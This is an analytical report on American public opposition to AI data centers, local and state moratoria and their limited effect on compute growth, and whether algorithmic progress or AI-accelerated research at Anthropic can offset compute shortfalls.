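The latest large poll on the pace of AI development, which AP-NORC conducted among 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

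Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. Fox News found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and a YouGov poll (2026) put it at 71% in early May. A clear majority held this view all year, but the questions differed in wording and in whether people could say they weren't sure, so the numbers don't show whether that majority grew or shrank.

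More Americans want AI to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not halt it. None of these questions mentioned data centers, and people may want slower AI development without wanting less data center construction, or vice versa.

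### A data center nearby

In March 2026 Gallup asked for the first time whether people would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents were opposed, including 48% of respondents who were strongly opposed, while only 7% were strongly in favor. Gallup has asked the same question about nuclear power plants since 2001, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63%. It was 53% in the March survey.

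The best evidence of change comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, which ended on 20 March, 49% of 1,330 citizens opposed new data centers in their area. In the second, which ran from mid-June to mid-July, 61% of 1,320 did. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* calls this the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise (42% in spring, 39% in summer).

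Annenberg and Gallup polled people in almost the same weeks, and their figures for opposition, 49% and 71%, probably differ mostly because the surveys offered different answers. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 30% did. Without those people, opponents made up about 70% in both surveys. The table shows the same adjustment for two polls from 2025, one by the news outlet Heatmap, as cited in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), and a Harvard survey described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

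| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | 42% | 44% | 49% |
| Harvard | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, first survey | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Annenberg, second survey | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |

Different samples and questions could explain some of the jump between 2025 and March 2026, but not the further rise within Annenberg's surveys. Heatmap's polls show the same trend. TechRadar reports that by August 2026, 75% of the 2,045 registered voters in Heatmap's poll opposed a data center near their community, and the share who strongly supported one had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

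People are more willing to have data centers built elsewhere than near them. In a poll by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), 43% of voters supported building data centers in the United States and 34% opposed it, but voters opposed having one in their own community. Rural voters in counties already fighting over a project were among the most hostile.

Democrats are more negative than Republicans on all three questions, but the parties are closer than they are on many issues.

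| Attitude | Poll | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61% | 69% | 54% |

Republicans have become more opposed to data centers. Change Research (2026) found in an earlier survey that 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported building one locally, but in April 2026, 53 to 55% were opposed.

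Udinmwen (2026), in *New report claims 'America hates data centers'*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who object to a project have more reason to attend than people who don't mind it, so the comments are not a representative sample of public opinion. In Annenberg's summer survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by 4.4 to one. If opponents were also twice as likely to speak, about 90% of comments would be negative. The count is therefore compatible with the polls and adds little to them, except as a measure of what local officials hear.

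### Why people object

Opponents of data centers give many reasons, and which ones are most common depends on how the pollster asks. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words in April, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including utility bills and taxpayers' money. In March, Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three reasons. According to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026), 72% agreed that electricity costs were part of the reason they were opposed, 64% agreed that water use was, and 41% agreed that noise was.

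Polls that list more possible concerns don't separate people's motives either. The advocacy group ARI (2026) had Morning Consult ask 2,202 registered voters in July about possible effects of data centers. Higher electricity bills, deals made without public input, and subsidies of unknown cost each concerned 77% of them, water use 74%, and noise 73%. People who dislike data centers seem to agree with almost any complaint a pollster suggests. Still, changing electricity rates would not remove the concerns about secrecy and subsidies, which were as common as the concern about bills.

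Harvard's Salata Institute describes a more useful study by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. In November 2025, 1,000 Americans answered questions about four projects in their area: a data center, a car factory, a large e-commerce warehouse and a petrochemical plant. They said how each would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. Ansolabehere estimated that expectations about quality of life mattered twice as much to support as expectations about electricity prices. Data centers had less support than car factories and warehouses but far more than petrochemical plants, which 52% opposed.

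Bills may have counted for less partly because most people expected them to rise. About two thirds thought a data center would raise local electricity prices, and a belief shared by supporters and opponents can't explain why they disagree. "Quality of life" is also a vague term, and people who dislike a project for any reason will probably say that it would make life worse. The study predates most of the rise in opposition, but Gallup's figures show a similar pattern. Opposition was 26 percentage points higher among people who worry about the environment than among those who don't (78% against 52%), but only 8 points higher among those who worry about the supply and price of energy.

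Electricity costs may better explain why opposition crosses party lines. In a January survey by Pew Research Center (2026), half of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment. The gap was smaller for home energy costs (44% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans), which were the most common complaint among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* also shows that more adults think data centers are good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%), and the balance on tax revenue is similar.

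Fear of AI itself seems to be a smaller part of local opposition. It accounts for most of the answers Gallup received that were not about resources, pollution, the neighborhood or money. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of frequent AI users opposed a data center nearby, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month, even though the two groups differed much more on whether AI would harm the country (29% against 54%). If people opposed data centers mainly because of AI, frequent users should accept them more readily than this. Local opposition also rose by 12 points while views of AI did not change, which also suggests that fear of AI is not the main cause.

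People can oppose a data center for both personal and environmental reasons. Kelly Harrison, 29, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she attends township meetings in Pennsylvania about a proposed 2-million-square-foot data center because she worries about noise, dirty air and the value of her home, as well as the wider environment.

### Whether money changes minds

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Support fell 14 points with the first $5 and only another 11 with the next $45, so many people apparently object to paying anything for a data center. Rules that make data centers cover their own grid costs would address that objection, but not concerns about noise or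 land.

It is less certain whether direct benefits would win people over. Nevada Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) describes research suggesting that opposition could soften if residents felt they benefited too. In a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy group, two thirds of voters wanted operators to sign agreements on community benefits before building. The group also argues that opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts". Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* fits that claim poorly. Among people who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Worried people may read more about the subject, but what they read hasn't reassured them.

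Developers could afford to pay. Giving 100,000 nearby households $50 a month would cost $60 million a year, about 0.3% of the $23 billion that the chips at a 1 GW site could earn in rent. But the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which found 65% of 3,200 adults opposed to a local data center, predicts that public support will be "costly and scarce". All of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions. People may accept a real payment after rejecting it in a survey, or take an offer as proof that the project will harm them.

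### Using AI while disliking it

AI use has grown despite public dislike of it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that, in their personal lives, the share of adults using AI daily rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share never using it fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that by February 2026 about one in four adults used chatbots daily, and that most people thought AI was advancing too quickly.

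Public hostility hasn't reduced demand for compute so far, but it can reduce supply by making it harder to find sites for data centers. Wider use of AI probably won't solve that problem, because frequent users oppose nearby data centers almost as much as everyone else does.

It is much less clear how many people vote on the issue. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centers featured prominently in major races before the midterms, and in Pennsylvania a majority of likely voters in every age group opposed building them. But an issue can be prominent in a campaign without mattering more to voters than prices or health care. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Opinion can also shift with the politicians involved. E&E News reports that views changed noticeably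 when Politico's poll linked data centers to President Trump.

Public opposition can affect a decision on a local data center even if the issue doesn't rank highly nationally. Gallup found about seven strong opponents for every strong supporter, so a council that approves a data center risks angering many more people than it pleases. National polls on AI are a poor guide to that risk because they include people in places where nobody has proposed a data center.

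### Outside the United States

In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people were about equally likely to be excited and nervous about AI, and many were both. Asians and Latin Americans were more likely to be excited, and Europeans and North Americans to be nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and excite only 29%.

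An international survey by Pew Research Center found similar contrasts. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. But Brazil was among the most concerned countries, so Latin America's enthusiasm may depend on whether a survey asks about AI products and services, as Ipsos does, or about AI in daily life, as Pew does.

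*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain the fear. Within the United States, however, frequent users are the least negative. Something else about rich countries, such as what people think they could lose, probably explains the difference between nations.

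If American communities turn data centers away, developers could look to places where people like AI more. Many American voters would accept that. In a Rainey Center poll, 48% wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% preferred to make building at home easier. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found that 49% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its environmental costs and 39% disagreed, with more disagreement in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. But people who like AI may still not want a data center nearby, as frequent users in the United States show. National pride may not increase support much either. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, an experiment in Germany, found that prompting people to think about digital sovereignty, meaning national control over computing,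 made them only marginally more willing to see more data centers built.

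## How local and national restrictions affect construction

Opposition usually stops a data center only when an official refuses or delays a permit. American officials did this far more often in 2026 than in earlier years, and voters mostly backed them. But restrictions had delayed only a few gigawatts of capacity by the autumn, because most of the data centers due in 2027 were already under construction. Much more of the capacity due in 2028 is at risk.

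### How opponents stop a project

Before building a data center, a developer often has to persuade a town or county to rezone the land. It also needs building permits, a grid connection, and state permits for air pollution and storm water. Opponents can object at each stage, and sometimes they win without a vote. Microsoft applied to rezone 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, for a data center. After residents protested, it withdrew the application in October 2025, before the village board had decided.

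Refusing permission doesn't always stop a project, because developers can sue, and a small township can rarely afford a long lawsuit against the developer of a multibillion-dollar site. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of the land. Within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead in return for payments toward fire services and farmland preservation. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) shows residents still rallying against the site that December, worried about electricity rates and water. The project officially broke ground in June 2026.

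Under a moratorium, a local government stops accepting data center applications for a set period while it writes permanent rules. A moratorium is easier to defend in court than a single refusal because it applies to everyone. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* (2026) explains that a moratorium generally needs a time limit, a nondiscriminatory scope and a valid public purpose, such as protecting health. Voters can also impose a permanent ban, as 88% of them did in Monterey Park, California, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

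Opponents also want to end tax breaks. Texas exempts large data centers from sales tax for 20 years, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost to the state of nearly $3.3 billion. Losing the exemption probably wouldn't stop many data centers. At the state rate of 6.25%, the tax on the $30 billion of computing hardware in a 1 GW site would be about $1.9 billion. Spread over five years, that would add roughly 4% to the site's yearly cost.

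### Moratoria in cities and states

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 data center moratoria in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. By October the total had exceeded 300. The monthly figures come from *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a running survey of local measures. In April the survey listed 222 measures, of which 148 were in force, 24 were still proposals, and the rest had ended or been replaced by newer versions. Some of the measures concerned solar farms, batteries or cryptocurrency mining. A running total of data center moratoria is therefore likely to be higher than the number in force.

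State lawmakers moved more slowly. Thompson and Richesin (2026) report that lawmakers in nine states had proposed statewide moratoria by mid-May, and McGuireWoods counted at least 15 by August. Maine's governor vetoed one in April.

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts (MW) or more. The state's environmental agency must stop reviewing most permit applications for them, unless it had accepted the application as complete by that day. The order doesn't affect permits from local governments, and it exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains.

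The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air quality and nearby communities. Quartz (2026) reported that it would last no more than a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no fixed deadline. In June the legislature had passed a broader bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order.

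New York's order looks to have had a modest effect so far. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the order has delayed just under 1 GW. Many of the other requests were probably speculative or years away from needing a state permit.

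Pennsylvania requires data center developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get the local government's consent before the state issues permits. A local council that opposes a project can therefore block it without passing a moratorium. Oregon has frozen air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027.

The freeze in Texas affected the most capacity. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up new large ones. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data center projects. The second order also affected developers who had planned to avoid the grid by using their own gas turbines, which need an air permit. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a long permit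 freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their US forecast. They expect the state to add nearly 30% of the country's new capacity in 2028.

### The midterms and what followed

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and in 46 they chose tighter control, either by approving restrictions or by rejecting proposals to encourage construction. The places that voted aren't a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already object. Even so, the results are lopsided enough that officials in similar places can expect voters to favor tighter control.

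Candidates who favored pauses also won several governorships. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity. His figures imply a national total of about 390 GW, nearly ten times what AI in the United States probably needed at the end of 2026, so developers will never build much of it. The 41% is a share of planned capacity, which makes it a poor measure of how much compute a pause would stop.

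In Texas, Greg Abbott's pause on environmental permits for data centers lasted less than eight weeks. Gina Hinojosa had warned that he would lift it after the election, in which she defeated him. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that Abbott's office told the environmental agency to resume permitting on 13 November and that the agency was issuing permits again by the 16th. Thomas had expected the election result to extend the pause.

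The reprieve may be short, because Hinojosa takes office in January and has pledged an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists union labor and an end to non-disclosure agreements among her conditions. A moratorium from her inauguration to the end of the legislative session on 31 May would last about four and a half months, or more than seven if it ran until new laws took effect in late summer. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need a deal with them. If the two sides can't agree during the 2027 session, a moratorium that depends on a new law could last until the next regular session in 2029.

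Thomas lists two other large states where plans could change:

| State | Planned capacity | What the new governor wants | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21.9 GW not yet under construction | Amy Acton favors a moratorium until data centers meet conditions, such as bringing their own energy | Republicans control both chambers of the legislature |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | Keisha Lance Bottoms favors a pause on all new construction | Democrats won control of the commission that sets utility terms |

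Cities continued to restrict data centers after the vote. On 9 November the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, unanimously extended its moratorium to 30 June 2027. Boise, Idaho, imposed a new one the next day, although nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. Memphis, where xAI built its first large data center, had passed a 135-day pause in October after a proposed 18-month pause failed in a tied vote. In November the councils in Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, were still discussing permanent rules.

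### How much capacity restrictions have stopped

The most widely quoted estimates of blocked or stalled construction are in dollars. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports a Data Center Watch finding that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gives $130 billion for a single quarter. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $156 billion would pay for about 3.5 GW. If the announced sums cover only land, buildings and power equipment, which cost about $14 billion per gigawatt, $156 billion would pay for about 11 GW.

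The dollar totals also count short delays together with cancellations. Cancellations alone rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands* (2026), published by Iceotope, which makes cooling equipment for data centers, later put the number for the year at more than 75. Even a count of cancellations can mislead, because a developer may have proposed several sites but intended to build on only one.

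SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found a much smaller effect. In October, it estimated that about 21 GW of planned capacity was in areas with moratoria, but only about 2.3 GW, in three projects, was likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Some of the other projects already had the affected permit, while others didn't need it or wouldn't need it until the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis's September estimate of delayed capacity was 1.5 GW.

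SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and has argued all year that moratoria matter less than people think. In June, its *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputed that widely repeated claim, which was based on Sightline's count of projects without visible construction. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu, SemiAnalysis used satellite images to show that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 GW that Sightline had counted for the whole country. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of the large cloud companies' own capacity at the end of 2026 by only 1%. But it also reports delays. In April it flagged one at Oracle's New Mexico site, which by June it expected to open in 2029 instead of 2026.

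| Measure | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction in the US, November 2026 | 56.7 GW | Thomas |
| Due to open in the US in 2027 | 38 GW | Tom's Hardware |
| Planned in areas with local moratoria | 21 GW | Tom's Hardware |
| Likely to be late because of those moratoria | 2.3 GW | Tom's Hardware |
| Due in 2028 in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | About 30 GW | Barkin and colleagues |

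If AI in the United States uses about 40 GW at the end of 2026 and all of the 38 GW due in 2027 is for AI, delaying 2.3 GW would leave US AI capacity 3% lower at the end of 2027. With compute growing 2.7-fold that year, a 3% shortfall equals about eleven days of growth.

A moratorium on new applications has little effect on buildings that already have their cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis expects worldwide data center capacity to grow by more than 50 GW in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identified 40 campuses totaling over 24 GW at an advanced stage of construction, most of them more than half finished. Companies had also signed nearly $1 trillion of non-cancelable leases in 2026.

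Counts of moratoria exaggerate the loss of compute because many moratoria, like Boise's, cover places with no planned projects. SemiAnalysis found that even Maine's proposed statewide ban would have affected less than 5 MW. But counts of delayed projects miss some losses, because a developer who sees opposition growing in a county can choose another site without ever announcing the first. The estimate of 2.3 GW also excludes the Texas permit freeze. Most importantly, it is a poor guide to later years. Most large projects take 18 to 24 months, so a permit that a developer can't get in early 2027 mainly affects capacity due in late 2028.

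Barkin and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 62.2 GW in 2028, most of which developers had not started building by November. Before the election, Barkin's team calculated that about 30 GW of the total would be in states with pro-pause governors if every pro-pause candidate won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won each race. Texas, Ohio and Georgia all elected governors who favor pauses, so the actual figure is probably closer to 30 GW.

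In the worst case, all 30 GW would be delayed until 2029, and US capacity in the example above would reach 110 GW at the end of 2028 instead of 140 GW. With chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, compute would grow 2-fold in 2028 instead of 2.5-fold. At the historical ratio, time horizons would double every 12 months that year instead of every nine. But US compute would be only about three months behind schedule at the end of 2028. If the 30% of capacity that UBS considered at risk were delayed instead, the setback would be about two months.

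Slower demand could reduce the setback further. In December SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of new AI capacity outside China in 2028 to 38 GW because it expected weaker revenue. That figure and the 62.2 GW measure different things, but if customers can't pay for every planned site, developers will abandon some that a moratorium would have delayed.

### Moving to another site

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a prohibition doesn't reduce the demand for computing, so the data center "simply goes elsewhere". This is probably right about most large projects, but it leaves out the delay. A developer who starts again has to repeat the feasibility study, land purchase and permitting, which sets the project back roughly 8 to 15 months, or longer if it also loses its place in the queue for a grid connection.

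The largest companies prepare several sites at once, so if one is blocked, they can move the chips intended for it to another that is nearly ready, as OpenAI did with capacity it had planned for Abilene. They therefore lose less time than a company with only one project, which has to wait.

Developers that leave Texas would be especially likely to lose time, because getting power often takes longer elsewhere. A developer that moves to a state more open to construction may avoid a seven-month moratorium but wait two years for power. Many will probably wait for the moratorium to end instead, particularly if they have already bought land in Texas.

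Like other delays, relocation slows the growth of compute only while it is becoming more common. The jump in moratoria during 2026 could make relocation increasingly common over the next two years.

Developers can also build abroad. After Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, many companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Moving American AI projects overseas would be harder. Developers would need US permission to export the chips and a foreign government with enough electricity available, and the war in Iran has made the Gulf riskier. Other countries also have restrictions (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). For the next two years, another US state is a more realistic alternative for most projects.

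### What the industry has offered

Companies have started to make concessions. Barkin and colleagues report that developers are offering credits toward household electricity bills, and that Google and Amazon's cloud business have begun to drop non-disclosure agreements with local governments. In Australia, the developer AirTrunk offered A$37 million to the community around a proposed A$3.7 billion data center, or 1% of the project's cost.

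There is little evidence that concessions have changed voters' minds. The concessions began before the midterms, and voters still chose tighter control almost everywhere they could vote on it directly. But many of the offers were only months old by then, and no one has compared places that received one with places that didn't. In Saline, the payments were part of a legal settlement, so they don't show that money persuaded residents.

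Concessions may work better with governors. In the states that Barkin and colleagues studied, nine of the 20 main candidates for governor wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or publishing information about water use. A developer can meet these conditions and keep building, and companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars on a site can usually afford the added cost.

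Amazon has also campaigned against restrictions, warning that the harm would last for generations, according to TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage*. Its argument is about national competition, while most complaints to councils are about bills, water and noise.

### Federal policy

In July 2025 President Trump tried to speed up construction by ordering agencies to accelerate federal permits for large AI data centers and make federal land available for them. But the approvals that opponents block are mostly state and local. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at overriding many state AI laws, but in it he told his advisers not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A federal law could take more power from states and towns, but members of Congress would have to vote for it knowing how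 their constituents had just voted.

Some members of Congress want a national pause instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. *Resolved* (2026), a guide for debaters, notes that their moratorium would end only when certain conditions were met, and compares it with California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until the federal government has a way to dispose of nuclear waste. The government has lacked one for decades. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for a pause, recommends in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) that any such law leave states and towns free to impose stricter rules.

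A national moratorium would slow compute growth far more than local ones, because developers could not move to another state. If it exempted projects already under construction, US data centers could still grow from about 40 GW to nearly 100 GW. After that, American compute could grow only by about 1.4-fold a year, as better chips were installed in existing buildings. If time horizons kept their historical relationship to compute growth, they would then double every 25 months, unless developers moved abroad. The moratorium bill is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto it.

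Congress is also considering limits on AI itself. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could lengthen the doubling time even if chips, power and money were plentiful.

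Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the limits followed that schedule, they would begin in mid-2028. In those 18 months, time horizons would double five times at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or between two and three times at the historical pace. Even at the historical pace, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at about the time the limits took effect.

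## Whether better algorithms and AI-run research can replace compute

METR found that AI's time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, faster than it would have if capability grew in strict proportion to compute. In that case, progress should have slowed after 2023, because growth in sales of AI compute fell from sixfold that year to 2.5-fold a year. Even at OpenAI, whose compute grew faster than the industry's, the time horizon should have doubled only about every six months.

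Some factor other than the amount of compute must have contributed more than it used to. A shortage of chips or data centers will slow progress less than the forecast implies if that factor can keep contributing as much. But if the extra contribution came from changes that developers can make only once, growth in the time horizon will eventually slow to the pace that compute allows.

### What reasoning models changed

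The speed-up began around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI fitted eight types of growth curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

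Developers made several changes at about that time, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. They gave much more compute to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successful attempts. They also let models use more compute on each task.

Both changes can raise capability quickly without much more total compute, but only for a while. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of a model's training compute. Increasing that amount tenfold makes the whole training run only 45% bigger. A second tenfold increase roughly quadruples the size of the run, and by then reinforcement learning depends on the supply of chips as much as everything else does. Compute per task is also limited, because at the costs in METR's original tests, developers could increase it roughly tenfold before people became cheaper.

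The effect of a one-time shift should fade once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute. By November 2026 it had not clearly faded, since METR's latest doubling time was still close to that for models released in 2024 and 2025. The shift explains well why growth sped up in 2024, but not why it was still fast two years later.

Developers may also have trained their models on the kinds of tasks in the tests. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate speed-up. To the extent that targeted training explains the fast growth in time horizons, developers have found a way to do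 better on tests rather than a general substitute for compute.

### How fast algorithms would have to improve

Better algorithms could also fill the gap. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's test on Llama and Qwen models put γ, the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute, at 0.454, so

growth of effective compute = (growth of the time horizon)^(1/0.454)

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow 13.7-fold a year. Doubling every 3.6 months requires about 160-fold growth a year. Any of this growth in effective compute that doesn't come from larger training runs has to come from better algorithms.

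| Growth of training compute per year | Algorithmic progress needed for a 7-month doubling | Algorithmic progress needed for a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3.0-fold a year | 36-fold a year |
| 2.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 65-fold |
| 2-fold | 6.8-fold | 81-fold |
| 1.37-fold (flat spending) | 10-fold | 120-fold |

Even with flat spending, algorithms would have to improve only about twice as fast as in the first row to keep the seven-month pace, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. To keep the 3.6-month pace while compute grows 2.5-fold, they would have to improve nearly four times as fast as in that row.

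Measured progress is slower than any figure in the table. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of published training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold over those six years, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest of these training runs used about one 50-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. Hans Gundlach and others found faster progress, 2.5-fold a year, at the largest scale. Both studies cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning.

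All such estimates are shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

The elasticity is just as uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval for past algorithmic progress runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year. If all of that range reflects uncertainty about the elasticity, the elasticity is between about 0.24 and 0.57. A 3.6-month doubling of time horizons would then need effective compute to grow between 58-fold and 15,000-fold a year, and even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with measured progress. More likely, the elasticity is higher for today's models than for Llama and Qwen, which predate reasoning models. With an elasticity of 1, a 3.6-month doubling would need effective compute to grow only tenfold a year. Fourfold growth in compute and 2.5-fold algorithmic progress,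 both close to measured rates, would supply that. This would resolve most of the puzzle, but it would also mean that time horizons depend more heavily on compute than before, leaving little hope of doing without it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could also be speeding up the search for better algorithms. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but didn't pay it.

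METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3.

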